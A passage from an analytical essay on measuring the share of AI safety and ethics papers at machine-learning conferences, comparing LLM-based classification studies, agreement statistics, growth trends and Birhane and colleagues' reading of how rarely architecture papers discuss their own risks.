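To check how much the labels depend on the model, Silva repeated both stages on samples, using the same prompts with Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model from a different family. The sample for the screen had 100 papers from each of the four classes. The sample for the second stage had 454 papers, including all 254 that focused on race, the study's main concern. Silva weighted the results to match the corpus. The two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep or drop them at the screen, and for 85% of the papers that reached the second stage on whether safety or ethics was central enough.

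Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each pass nine papers in ten at random, without reading any, they will agree on 82%, because both pass 81% and both reject 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write A for the observed agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance. The most that two raters can improve on chance is 1 − E, and the improvement they achieve is A − E. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

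κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

It is 0 when the raters do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. If one rater passes a fraction a of the papers and the other a fraction b, then

E = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

For centrality, Silva reports an agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.46. Solving the first formula for E gives

E = (A − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.85 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.72

Chance alone would therefore produce about 72% agreement. That leaves 28 percentage points for the models to gain, and they gained 13.

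The figures also show where the models disagreed. Silva's model passed 77% of the candidates. For chance agreement to be 72%, Gemma must have passed about 91%. Out of every 100 candidates, the decisions must then have been roughly as follows:

| | Gemma passes | Gemma rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Silva's model passes | 76 | 1 |
| Silva's model rejects | 14 | 9 |

In nearly all the disagreements, Gemma would have kept a paper that Silva's model rejected. Of the 24 papers that at least one model rejected, both rejected only nine. If Gemma had made the decisions, Silva would have confirmed about 7,600 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408. These figures don't separate safety from ethics, but even if the second stage had rejected no safety candidates, the safety share would have been 4.6% rather than 3.1%.

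The models also agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people, but kappa for that question was 0.70. The answers were more evenly split between yes and no, so chance agreement was only about 50%. At the screen, both models dropped nearly nine papers in ten, so chance agreement was about 78%. Kappa was still 0.89 because the models disagreed on only 2% of papers, though in a corpus of this size that is about 1,400 papers.

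Silva points out that kappa can fall sharply when one answer dominates, and also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this. AC1 calculates chance agreement as 2m(1 − m), where m is the two raters' average pass rate. With m at about 84%, chance agreement is 27% and AC1 is 0.79, which looks much better than the kappa of 0.46. For someone counting safety papers, the table is more useful than either coefficient because it shows that a more lenient model would raise the count.

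Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked 120 decisions by their language model. That figure appears to be raw agreement, because they also report that the two agreed on 111 examples, and 111/120 is exactly 0.925. The model matched one person on 109 decisions and the other on 113. All 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check doesn't cover safety papers that the keywords missed.

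### What the human check covered

Silva's study has two authors, one of whom read the 131 cases, across 124 papers, in which DeepSeek and Gemma disagreed about a label used in the findings. The human label matched the study's label in 96 cases (73%). For centrality, the labels matched in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter model.

At the screening stage, the author sided with the study's model in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, such as one on statistical bias or on the security of a narrow model. Silva designed the screen to err toward keeping such papers, which the second stage is supposed to remove.

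For this check, Silva read only titles and abstracts and applied the definitions in the prompts, so it tests whether the model followed those definitions, not whether they are good. Because there was only one reader, we can't tell how often another person would have decided differently. The paper also doesn't make clear whether Silva could see the models' labels while deciding. Most importantly, nobody systematically read the papers on which the two models agreed, so the 73% does not estimate accuracy across the corpus, as Silva acknowledges.

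### The same papers under two definitions

Silva also compared the screening labels with those of Roytburg and Miller. Matching titles within each conference and year linked 4,317 papers, about 79% of those that Roytburg and Miller had kept from the conferences in both studies. In the data that Roytburg and Miller released, explainability papers have a separate label. The table shows how Silva's screen classified the papers under each label:

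| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies mostly agree on what counts as ethics research, but Silva classifies only 27.3% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. The final overlap may be smaller, because these labels come from the screen, before the centrality check removed nearly a third of Silva's safety candidates.

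The main cause is how the studies define safety research. Roytburg and Miller include work on robustness, uncertainty and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement). Silva classifies most such work as reliability, so a method that helps a model classify foggy images more accurately counts as safety research only under Roytburg and Miller's definition.

Silva suggests that readers who prefer the broad definition add the reliability class to the safety class. That raises the overlap to 58.3%, which still leaves about four in ten papers outside it. Most of these are in general machine learning, where Silva says safety vocabulary has another sense. One example is "conservative" reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards while staying close to behaviour it already has data on. If Silva is right, Gemini wrongly accepted many papers. It is also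 possible that Silva's screen missed relevant papers. The comparison can't show which happened, because nobody read the disputed papers.

The disagreement is greatest at the venues where most architecture papers appear. Silva's screen classified 96.6% of the matched papers from FAccT as ethics or safety, but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS.

The comparison also includes only papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept, so it can't show how many of Silva's safety papers their keywords missed. Only about 680 of Silva's 3,172 safety candidates are among the matched papers. Many of the others probably come from NeurIPS and ICML in 2025, which Roytburg and Miller couldn't include, but some may have failed the keyword filter.

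### Limits of the method

All four projects judge a paper's subject from its title and abstract. But about half the articles in ETO's database, which covers every field of research, have no abstract, so the classifier may have only the title. Silva limits the input to 2,000 characters, which could cut off a remark about risk at the end of a long abstract.

Silva's second stage records whether an abstract mentions harm to people, even in only one sentence. This is close to what a mention rate requires, but the model labels only the papers that passed the screen. That leaves out the other 60,916 papers, where ordinary architecture papers end up.

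The prompt also determines much of the result. Silva counts interpretability research (working out what happens inside a model) as safety even when the model is a toy, and 761 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about interpretability. Without them the safety share would fall from 3.1% to about 2.1%. Silva also treats image classifiers separately, so the safety share rises if researchers apply the same kind of attack to language models instead, even though their purpose may not have changed.

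Classes with similar names can cover different papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, from the Tracker's creators, found that adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. Silva found that more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about interpreting and understanding models. The two corpora differ, but another likely reason for the different results is that the studies classify attacks on vision models differently.

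Two models can also make the same mistake, especially when they follow the same prompt. Suppose both of Silva's models wrongly drop the same 1% of the papers outside the safety and ethics classes, and all of these are really about safety. About 610 safety papers would then be missing, equal to 28% of the confirmed safety total. Silva's validation sample contained 200 dropped papers, so it would include about two of these, and the human check would skip both because the models agreed. To find such errors, people would have to read a random sample of dropped papers, including those the models agree on.

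Results may also shift when researchers replace the model. If Google withdraws Gemini 2.5 Flash, nobody will be able to rerun Roytburg and Miller's filter exactly. Silva's models have openly available weights, so others can keep copies, but Silva ran them at a setting that allows random variation, so a borderline abstract might get a different label on a rerun. How much a new model changes the count depends on the question. With Gemma, the screen would have kept 12.5% of the corpus instead of 12.1%, but the pass rate for centrality would have risen from 77% to about 91%. If researchers switched models between two years of an annual count, a change of that size could look like sudden growth in safety research. To avoid this, they would have to relabel the earlier years' papers with the new model.

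## How the share of safety papers has changed

Two studies have counted safety papers at conferences year by year. At the ten conferences Silva studied, safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. At the three conferences in the AI Safety Research Tracker, they rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Each study used the same models and prompts for every year, so a change of model can't explain the growth.

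Estimates for AI research in general are lower and have changed less. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety, or 2% of all AI articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, again about 2%.

Safety articles made up about 3% of AI research articles from 2019 to 2024, the period covered by ETO's newest data. This estimate is calculated from ETO's country figures. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, which is 21% of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. The same calculation for all AI research gives between 1.8 and 1.9 million articles.

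| Source | Corpus | What counts as safety | Period | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences | Narrow: aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| AI Safety Research Tracker | 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Narrow: frontier safety and misalignment | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | 4.2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including workshops | Broad: also robustness, uncertainty and verification | 2020–2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | 2.8%, or 3.4% with papers that mix safety and ethics |
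| ETO, previous edition | English-language AI articles | Very broad | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| ETO, newest data | English-language AI articles | Very broad | 2019–2024 | About 3% |

The rise from 2% to 3% may not be a trend. Rounding could account for part of it, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes changes to the underlying database, including better data on authors' affiliations and a larger classification of research fields. Such changes can have a large effect on the counts. In the previous edition, 30% of about 45,000 safety articles, or roughly 13,500, had an American author. The newest count is 11,829. Moving the window forward by a year replaced 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the number, because ETO reports that American safety research grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the drop must come from the revised data.

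### Why the levels differ

ETO has the broadest definition, but its share is well below the latest conference figures. This is mostly because ETO's share is an average over six years, while 6.4% and 8.3% are figures for a single recent year. From 2019 to 2024, 585 of the Tracker's 31,566 papers were safety papers, or 1.9%. ETO's share over the same six years is about 3%, so the broad definition produces the higher figure.

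The gap would probably be wider if ETO's corpus resembled the conferences. About 10% of the AI articles in the corpus apply AI to medicine, and State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, is one of the ten companies with the most AI articles. Articles on forecasting electricity demand add to the total but are rarely about safety.

AI research has also grown fastest in countries where safety makes up a smaller share of it, which holds the worldwide share down. By ETO's counts, safety makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with an American author, 1.5% of those with a Chinese author and 1.2% of those with an Indian author. Between 2019 and 2024, AI research grew by 35% in the United States, 119% in China and 212% in India. Safety research still grew faster than AI research as a whole in all three countries.

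Roytburg and Miller's 2.8% is close to Silva's 3.1% largely by coincidence. Silva's screen classified only about a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's matched safety papers as safety, so the two totals consist mostly of different papers. Roytburg and Miller's broader definition raises their share, but leaving out NeurIPS and ICML in 2025 lowers it, because both conferences are large and safety research was common that year.

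### The jump between 2023 and 2024

The two yearly series follow nearly the same path:

| Year | Silva: safety papers | Silva: share | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021–2022 | 126 | 0.7% | 79 | 0.8% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 744 | 6.1% |
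| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | – | – | 999 | 8.3% |

In both series, the share was 1.5% in 2023 and more than two and a half times as high in 2024. It has since risen by about two percentage points a year, so 2024 looks like the start of a steady rise.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the studies aren't independent. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supply 59% of Silva's corpus, and the two studies have exactly the same number of papers from these conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Both also used DeepSeek models and nearly identical class names. If DeepSeek's models tend to misclassify some kind of language-model paper as safety research, both series would contain the same error.

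ETO is a more independent check because it uses a different classifier and a much larger corpus. It also found an especially large increase, but in 2023. That fits the conference figures reasonably well, because authors submitted their ICLR 2024 papers in the autumn of 2023.

Silva notes that the timing matches accounts that date the institutional rise of AI safety to 2023. It also coincides with the turn to large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences, including the three the Tracker covers. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a "language model" keyword through 2022, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

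More research on language models would produce more safety papers even if researchers' interest in safety stayed the same. If a fixed fraction of language-model papers dealt with safety, the number of safety papers would have grown about fourfold between 2023 and 2025. It grew eightfold in Silva's corpus and more than sevenfold in the Tracker's. On this rough comparison, something other than the growth of language-model research has to explain the remaining doubling. Part of it may come from Silva's definition, which includes attacks on language models but not on image classifiers.

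Abrupt growth is also common in AI research. Khanbayov and Kurban describe subjects that stayed marginal for years and then surged at several conferences within one to three years. Reinforcement learning grew smoothly, but papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, went from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, a 16-fold increase. The Tracker's safety papers went from 48 to 744 over the same years, almost the same multiple. The speed of the rise in safety papers therefore isn't evidence of alarm about AI, because researchers moved just as quickly into diffusion models, which have little to do with safety.

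### Growth in number and growth in share

The number of safety papers can grow because safety takes up a larger part of the conferences or because the conferences themselves grow. The two effects multiply:

growth in number = growth in share × growth of the corpus

In Silva's data, the number of safety papers grew 38-fold, from 34 to 1,282, while the corpus grew 2.9-fold, from 6,946 papers to 20,160. The share of safety papers therefore grew about 13-fold. The number of safety papers in the Tracker grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, because their share grew 25-fold and the corpus grew 4.4-fold.

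*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, though one of the five conferences didn't meet in 2014. A subject that kept a constant share of these papers would have grown tenfold. In Silva's corpus, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed at roughly 5–7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

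ETO's growth figures measure the number of safety articles, not their share of AI research. Safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, so the number of articles roughly quadrupled. Between 2017 and 2022, it grew by 315%, while AI research as a whole more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The safety share therefore roughly doubled at most over that period. The 2% share is an average over six years, so it doesn't show any rise within them.

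Even the 13-fold growth in share depends heavily on a very small starting count. If Silva's models had identified ten more safety papers in 2020, the share would have grown only tenfold. The Tracker's share grew less than ninefold over the same five years, mainly because it started higher, at 0.7%.

The threshold for calling a paper a safety paper makes a larger difference. Silva's first stage, a lenient screen, gave a share about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final one in every year. Under that screen, the share rose from about 2% to about 8%, only a fourfold increase. Silva takes the roughly constant gap as a sign that the screen's leniency didn't create the trend, which seems right. The constant gap also makes the rise of about six percentage points a more reliable result than any multiple.

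The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, which accepted 11,979 papers that year, up from about 7,000 in 2025. The 2025 count also includes NeurIPS, so comparing its 744 safety papers with the 999 in 2026 understates the growth in number. The shares are easier to compare because safety papers are about equally common at all three conferences.

Some of the growth may also reflect a change in where researchers publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that the latest safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. If people who used to post their results online now submit them to NeurIPS, the share of safety papers there rises without any increase in safety research. Neither conference series shows whether this has happened.

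The share of safety papers can rise even when the number of other papers grows by much more. Silva's conferences published 1,248 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2020, and nearly 12,000 more papers on other subjects.

### What grew and what didn't

Three technical subjects account for 72% of Silva's 2,182 safety papers: interpretability (761), red-teaming (422), and alignment training, or training a model to behave as its developers intend (398). The same subjects account for 60% of the Tracker's safety papers, where the next largest group is adversarial robustness.

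The mix of subjects among safety papers has changed. In 2020, 56% of the safety papers in Silva's data were about understanding models, mainly through interpretability. By 2025 that share had fallen to 32.5%, although the number of these papers rose from 19 to about 417, or from 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers. Over the same period, work on attacking, defending and constraining models, which includes red-teaming and alignment training, grew from 18% to 60% of safety papers, or from about six papers to about 770.

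Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Those shares work out to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the subject stayed about the same size while the rest of safety research grew. Silva writes that it almost disappeared, but only its share of safety papers shrank.

Research on the dangers that feature most in public debate is rare at these conferences. Silva counts 28 papers in six years, or 1.3% of the safety papers, on four subjects combined: controlling models that may be working against their developers, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. The Tracker has 101 such papers, or 4.3%, and more than half of them are tests for dangerous capabilities. The Tracker covers two more years, 2019 and 2026, which may explain part of the difference.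 The two studies may also classify such tests differently. Many safety researchers work on these subjects outside the conferences, so the counts don't measure the total effort.

Governance has remained a very small subject in both studies. Policy and governance papers make up about 1% of each safety class, with 21 in Silva's and 26 of 2,328 in the Tracker's. Silva places another 183 papers on governance and law under ethics, of which 140 are about regulation and standards, 25 about AI in the public sector, and 18 about discrimination and rights law. Even with these 183 papers, governance makes up only 0.3% of Silva's corpus.

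Audits of AI systems could also count as governance research, since regulators may rely on them. Silva classifies 178 audit papers under ethics and 13 under safety, and including them raises the share to only 0.6%. The share is lower at the conferences that publish new architectures, because most governance research appears at conferences devoted to ethics. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, and Silva finds that machine-learning conferences rarely publish work on governance.

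As safety research has grown, its abstracts have also remained about as likely to mention harm to people. Silva's model found such a mention in 246 of the 2,182 safety abstracts, or 11.3%. The rate was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025. The number of such abstracts rose from about 17 to about 229, which readers could mistake for a large change in attitude if they looked only at the counts.

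The earlier period has only 17 abstracts, so its rate is uncertain, and a modest rise or fall since then could easily go unnoticed. The flat rate is still a little surprising, because interpretability has become a smaller part of safety research and only 2% of its abstracts mention harm to people, compared with 17% for alignment training and 22% for red-teaming. If the rate within each subject had stayed the same, the overall rate should have risen. Perhaps red-teaming papers mention such harm less often than they used to, but Silva doesn't report rates for each subject by year.

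The 11.3% also depends on a strict rule. An abstract doesn't count if it refers only to "harmful content" in general or only to catastrophic risk, so more authors must have had some danger in mind than the figure suggests. But 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm. Many interpretability papers probably belong to this group, since their authors can explain how a model represents a fact without saying what might go wrong.

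### Why a rising total says little about architecture papers

We can't tell from this growth whether researchers who design new architectures have become more likely to discuss safety. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers a year, and 20 of them are safety papers. All the safety papers use safety vocabulary, and so do 5% of the other 980, which is 49 papers. In total, 69 papers, or 6.9%, use safety vocabulary.

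A few years later, 80 of the 1,000 papers are about safety. Safety vocabulary still appears in 5% of the 920 capability papers, or 46 papers, so the total is 126, or 12.6%. The share of papers with safety vocabulary has nearly doubled, entirely because there are more safety papers.

In general, let S be the share of safety papers, r the mention rate among all other papers, and V the share of all papers with safety vocabulary. Then

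V = S + r × (1 − S)

and the rate among the other papers is

r = (V − S) / (1 − S)

The total can rise even while the other authors lose interest. If r fell from 5% to 2% in the example, V would still increase from 6.9% to 9.8%. If r stayed at 5%, Silva's actual safety shares for 2020 and 2025 would double V from 5.5% to 11.0%.

Calculating r requires V and S for the same papers, using a full-text search. The result would also be an average over every kind of paper outside safety. In the example, all 46 papers with safety vocabulary could be about medical applications or new datasets, and none about architectures. To find the rate for architecture papers, researchers have to read those papers separately.

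## What architecture papers say about their own risks

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known close reading of machine-learning papers. It covers the main parts of 100 highly cited papers from across the field, including some architecture papers. One paper discussed possible negative impacts, another mentioned them, and the other 98 did neither. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, reports on the same study.

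### A hundred papers, sentence by sentence

The sample is the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane and colleagues reasoned that authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers from their own community, and that the page limit forces them to choose what to emphasize. Their choices therefore show what they expect the community to value, and the citations show that the community took up the work. The team sampled two periods ten years apart to avoid picking up only short-lived trends.

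Six researchers, with backgrounds ranging from robotics to philosophy, spent more than a year analyzing the papers. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and annotated over 3,500 sentences, recording which values each sentence upheld. A value was any property presented as desirable, such as speed or accuracy. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, added other values as they found them, and had 59 after merging near-synonyms.

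Of the papers, 96 upheld performance, 89 generalization, 84 efficiency and 77 novelty. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the team was looking for such values. The thesis gives a lower figure for generalization, 79%, probably because the published study also counts related values such as flexibility as generalization.

The team also gave each paper a single score for how far its authors considered negative consequences:

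| Step on the scale | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mention of negative potential | 98 |
| Mention without discussion | 1 |
| Discussion | 1 |
| Discussion that deepens understanding of the negative potential | 0 |

A discussion reached the top step of the scale if it was as detailed as authors' usual treatment of technical implications, whether or not it convinced the annotators.

A similar scale measured how well authors connected their project to a need in society. Authors mentioned no such need in 68% of papers and argued rigorously for the connection in only 4%. However, the individual scores that Birhane and colleagues list in an appendix show 71 papers with no mention of a need, the same figure as in the thesis. One listed paper has a score of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. These discrepancies don't affect the negative-impact scores, which match the published totals.

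*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which is about detecting news articles written by language models, is the only paper that discusses negative impacts. *SuperGLUE*, which presents a benchmark for language understanding, briefly mentions them. Neither is an architecture paper, and the first is about a misuse of AI, so it would count as a safety paper under most definitions. If it is excluded, only one of the remaining 99 papers mentions negative impacts.

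Many of the 100 papers concern topics such as matrix factorisation or convergence proofs, where there is little specific to say about harm. Others concern identifying people in images, swapping faces or synthesising video. Birhane and colleagues found no mention in these papers of facial surveillance, deepfakes or misleading videos, although other researchers had already studied those harms extensively. This omission is better evidence of neglect than the total of 98, because the harms were well known and closely related to the work.

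Two annotators scored each paper in 40% of the sample. Their weighted kappa was 0.79 for negative potential and 0.60 for societal need. Weighted kappa adapts kappa to ordered scales by treating a one-step disagreement as less serious than a three-step one.

The 0.79 must depend on very few papers, because nearly every paper scored zero. Suppose two annotators read 40 papers and record only whether the authors mention negative potential. Both find a mention in the same two papers, and one of them finds a mention in a third. They agree on 39 papers, or 97.5%, while chance agreement is about 88.3%, so

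κ = (0.975 − 0.883) / (1 − 0.883) ≈ 0.79

One more disagreement of the same kind would lower kappa to 0.64. The main result is less sensitive to annotation errors, since even if the annotators had overlooked a mention in five papers, 93 out of 100 would still have contained none.

### Could a program have done the reading?

Birhane and colleagues argue that manual reading is necessary at every step. Researchers often express values indirectly or in ways that make sense only in context, and a fixed word list misses any value its compilers didn't anticipate. Automatic methods also detect obvious values more readily, which distorts any comparison between common and subtle ones.

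They tested this with their own annotations. For each value with at least 20 annotated sentences, they trained a simple statistical classifier that used only which words a sentence contained. They set aside 300 sentences for testing and measured performance with F1, which combines purity (the share of flagged sentences that are relevant) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × purity × sensitivity / (purity + sensitivity)

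A classifier has an F1 of 0.5 if it catches half the relevant sentences and half the sentences it flags are relevant. The classifiers for most values scored about 0.5 or less, and the one for unifying ideas, a fairly common value, scored 0. Those for performance and accuracy scored above 0.75 because authors express these values with a small set of words, such as "accurate" and "errors". Birhane and colleagues also ran the classifiers on all NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020 and found a broadly similar ranking of values, but they warn readers to be highly sceptical of that result.

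The test didn't cover negative potential because only two papers mentioned it, which left almost nothing for a classifier to learn from. The team also avoided pretrained language models to keep out biases these might introduce. So the experiment shows that simple word statistics are bad at detecting subtle values, but it doesn't show that a current language model would miss a paragraph on misuse.

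Word lists worked better in a larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), which extended the work to 226,600 abstracts from 86 publication venues between 2013 and 2022. The study defined ten values. Two people each labelled the same 1,032 sentences, all from different abstracts, and settled their disagreements by discussion. On the test sentences, the word lists reached F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88 and did better than a prompted language model on at least five of the ten values. The language model was slightly better at detecting novelty and simplicity.

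The higher scores may reflect an easier task, because ten broad values are easier to tell apart than several dozen narrow ones. Abstracts also follow conventions. Jiang and colleagues note that authors often signal novelty with stock phrases like "propose a technique", which a word list can match.

Two of the ten values are close to the subject of risk. One combines fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, and the other covers societal implications. But societal implications include promised benefits, such as a new model that will help doctors, and Jiang and colleagues have no scale for negative impacts. They found that seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts from AI subfields over the decade, but they don't identify the seven in their summary of the trend, so we can't use it to say whether AI researchers wrote more about ethics.

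The titles of the 100 papers offer a small test of searching for risk by keyword. Of nine words that a researcher might choose (safety, risk, harm, misuse, alignment, ethics, societal, governance and regulation), only "risk" appears, and only in one title, *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction: Risk Bounds, Margin Bounds, and Regularization*. That match is a false positive because the title uses "risk" in its statistical sense. The search also misses both papers in which the annotators found negative potential.

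Twelve of the 100 papers are about adversarial attacks or model robustness. They are safety papers under a broad definition, but Birhane and colleagues scored all twelve at 0 for negative potential. One presents an attack on image classifiers that uses a limited number of queries. The paper could have discussed who might use such an attack, but the annotators found no mention of negative consequences in the parts they read.

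### What a sample of famous papers can support

Birhane and colleagues call their method purposive sampling, which means choosing documents because they are especially informative. The sample shows that a paper could be accepted at a leading conference and become one of the most cited of its year without mentioning negative consequences. This finding applies to papers that other researchers were using as models, few of which would have appeared in a random sample.

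Two of the 100 papers mention any negative potential, but the sample covers only highly cited papers, which differ from the rest of the field. The range that a random sample would suggest for the whole field, about 0.2% to 7%, therefore doesn't apply. One difference is that 55% of the sampled papers from 2018 and 2019 had an author from a company. The share in 2019 was 30% for all ICML papers and 35% for all NeurIPS papers, according to an earlier study that Birhane and colleagues cite. If company authors write about harm more or less often than academics do, the sample will give a distorted rate.

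The comparison between the two periods is also weak evidence of a change. Both papers that mention any negative potential date from 2019, but 53 of the 100 papers come from the later period, so two papers picked at random would both come from it about 28% of the time.

Birhane and colleagues describe qualitative analysis as an effort to understand a particular set of papers, and they leave generalisation to future work. They still conclude that the discipline as a whole frequently neglects societal needs and harms. Their sample makes that plausible, but a wider sample would be needed to establish it.

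The sample also ends before conferences began asking authors to write about impact and before chatbots made language models familiar to the public, so repeating the study on recent papers would be valuable. *Examining Axiological Assumptions in Machine Learning Publications* (Malhotra, 2025) describes a study of almost the same design, also on influential papers from leading conferences. The abstract doesn't give the number of papers or any results, so it can't serve as independent confirmation.

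### The architecture papers in the sample

Because Birhane and colleagues published a score for every paper, readers can pick out the architecture papers. By the rule for identifying such papers, nine from 2018 and 2019 qualify:

| Model | Conference | New structure | Need in society |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | ICML 2019 | Scales an image network's depth, width and input resolution together | No mention |
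| Simplified graph convolution | ICML 2019 | Removes the nonlinear steps between layers of a network for graphs | No mention |
| Self-attention GAN | ICML 2019 | Adds attention layers to an image generator | No mention |
| ViLBERT | NeurIPS 2019 | Processes pictures and text in two linked streams | No mention |
| BIVA | NeurIPS 2019 | Stacks many layers of hidden random variables | No mention |
| Glow | NeurIPS 2018 | Builds an image generator from reversible convolutions | Stated but not justified |
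| Neural ODE | NeurIPS 2018 | Replaces a stack of layers with a differential equation | No mention |
| DiffPool | NeurIPS 2018 | Learns to merge the nodes of a graph into clusters | No mention |
| PointCNN | NeurIPS 2018 | Extends convolution to sets of points in space | No mention |

All nine scored 0 for negative potential. Three borderline papers also scored 0, so the result doesn't depend on how strictly we apply the rule. *IMPALA* has "Architectures" in its title but is about distributing training across many machines, *XLNet* combines a new training objective with some changes to the network, and *Efficient Neural Architecture Search* presents a method for finding architectures rather than a particular one. The result doesn't depend on the period either, since Collobert and Weston's *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2008) also scored 0.

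These nine papers are an illustration, not an estimate of how often architecture papers discuss their own risks. Even if the true rate were as high as 28%, a random sample of nine would have about a 1 in 20 chance of containing no mentions. The sample excludes the original transformer paper because it appeared in 2017. The annotators also skipped the experiments, so the scores don't cover incidental mentions there, such as a result on a test for bias.

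The architecture papers seem slightly more inward-looking than the rest. Eight of the nine mention no need in society, compared with 28 of the other 44 papers from 2018 and 2019. The difference would nearly disappear if two of the eight had mentioned one, so it may well be chance.

Some of these papers could have discussed risks that are easy to identify. EfficientNet reported a network that was more accurate than the previous best model, with 8.4 times fewer parameters and 6.1 times the speed. A network that small is easier to run on phones, in hospitals and on surveillance cameras. Birhane and colleagues found that papers usually present efficiency as a way to build larger systems. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources, and none offered evidence that greater efficiency would help communities with little computing power. So the papers rarely examined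 the consequences of efficiency, good or bad.

A statement about the risks of the differential-equation model or the simplified graph network would probably be general enough to apply to any improvement in machine learning. Birhane and colleagues criticise such vague remarks, and describe the two discussions they found as mostly abstract and hypothetical. If every architecture paper included such a remark, the mention rate would reach 100%, but readers would learn almost nothing about particular architectures.

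Birhane and colleagues included a short but specific statement about the risks of their own study. They judged most risks to be minimal, but were concerned that their scores might cast individual authors in a negative light. To reduce that risk, they left authors' names off the examples quoted in the main text.

### When the risk belongs to the field

Real statements about risk can be hard to score, as *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows. The paper examines how looped models work. These models pass their input through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation on a hard problem without needing more parameters. In the NeurIPS checklist, the paper answers yes when asked whether it discusses positive and negative impacts. It describes the impacts of its own work as negligible, but says the field has "clear potential negative impacts"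 and refers readers to the appendices.

Only one of the nine search words, "societal", appears in this answer, in the clause where the paper calls its impact negligible. The clause acknowledging a danger contains none of them. Birhane and colleagues' annotators read only four parts of each paper and would have skipped the checklist and the appendices, so they might have scored the paper 0 even if the appendix contains a careful discussion.

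Someone who read the whole paper would still have to decide whether the authors are describing the risks of their own contribution or those of the field. They deny that their contribution has much impact but accept that the line of research does. That seems reasonable for an analysis of existing models, but it would be less convincing in a paper that introduces a looped architecture, because the field's risks come from the models its researchers build. A study of how often papers discuss their own risks should therefore record whether authors discuss the risks of their contribution or only those of the wider field.

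### Reports on whole models

Companies that release a complete model often describe their safety tests in a technical report or an accompanying system card, a document about the model's behaviour and risks. These documents don't fit easily into a count of architecture papers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is an extreme case. It describes risks and safety measures at length but withholds the architecture, citing competition and safety.

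Suppose a company publishes a paper on a new router in March and releases a language model that uses it in September, with a 40-page report on dangerous requests, bias and cyber attacks. A reader who scored only the March paper would correctly record no discussion of safety, but would miss the thorough discussion in the September report. That report covers the risks of the finished model, not those of the router.

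Assessing the product doesn't fully replace assessing the router. If the model answers a dangerous request, the cause could be the training data, the safety training or the way the router distributes text. Testers can't tell which without varying them one at a time. Other developers may also use the March paper's router in a model with different data and weaker safeguards, and the September tests don't apply to that model.

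### Safety research on existing architectures

Outside researchers sometimes examine an architecture's risks later. They have done this for mixture-of-experts models, whose structure affects how well safety training works. Developers normally train a finished language model to refuse dangerous requests. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that this training can appear to succeed for the wrong reason.

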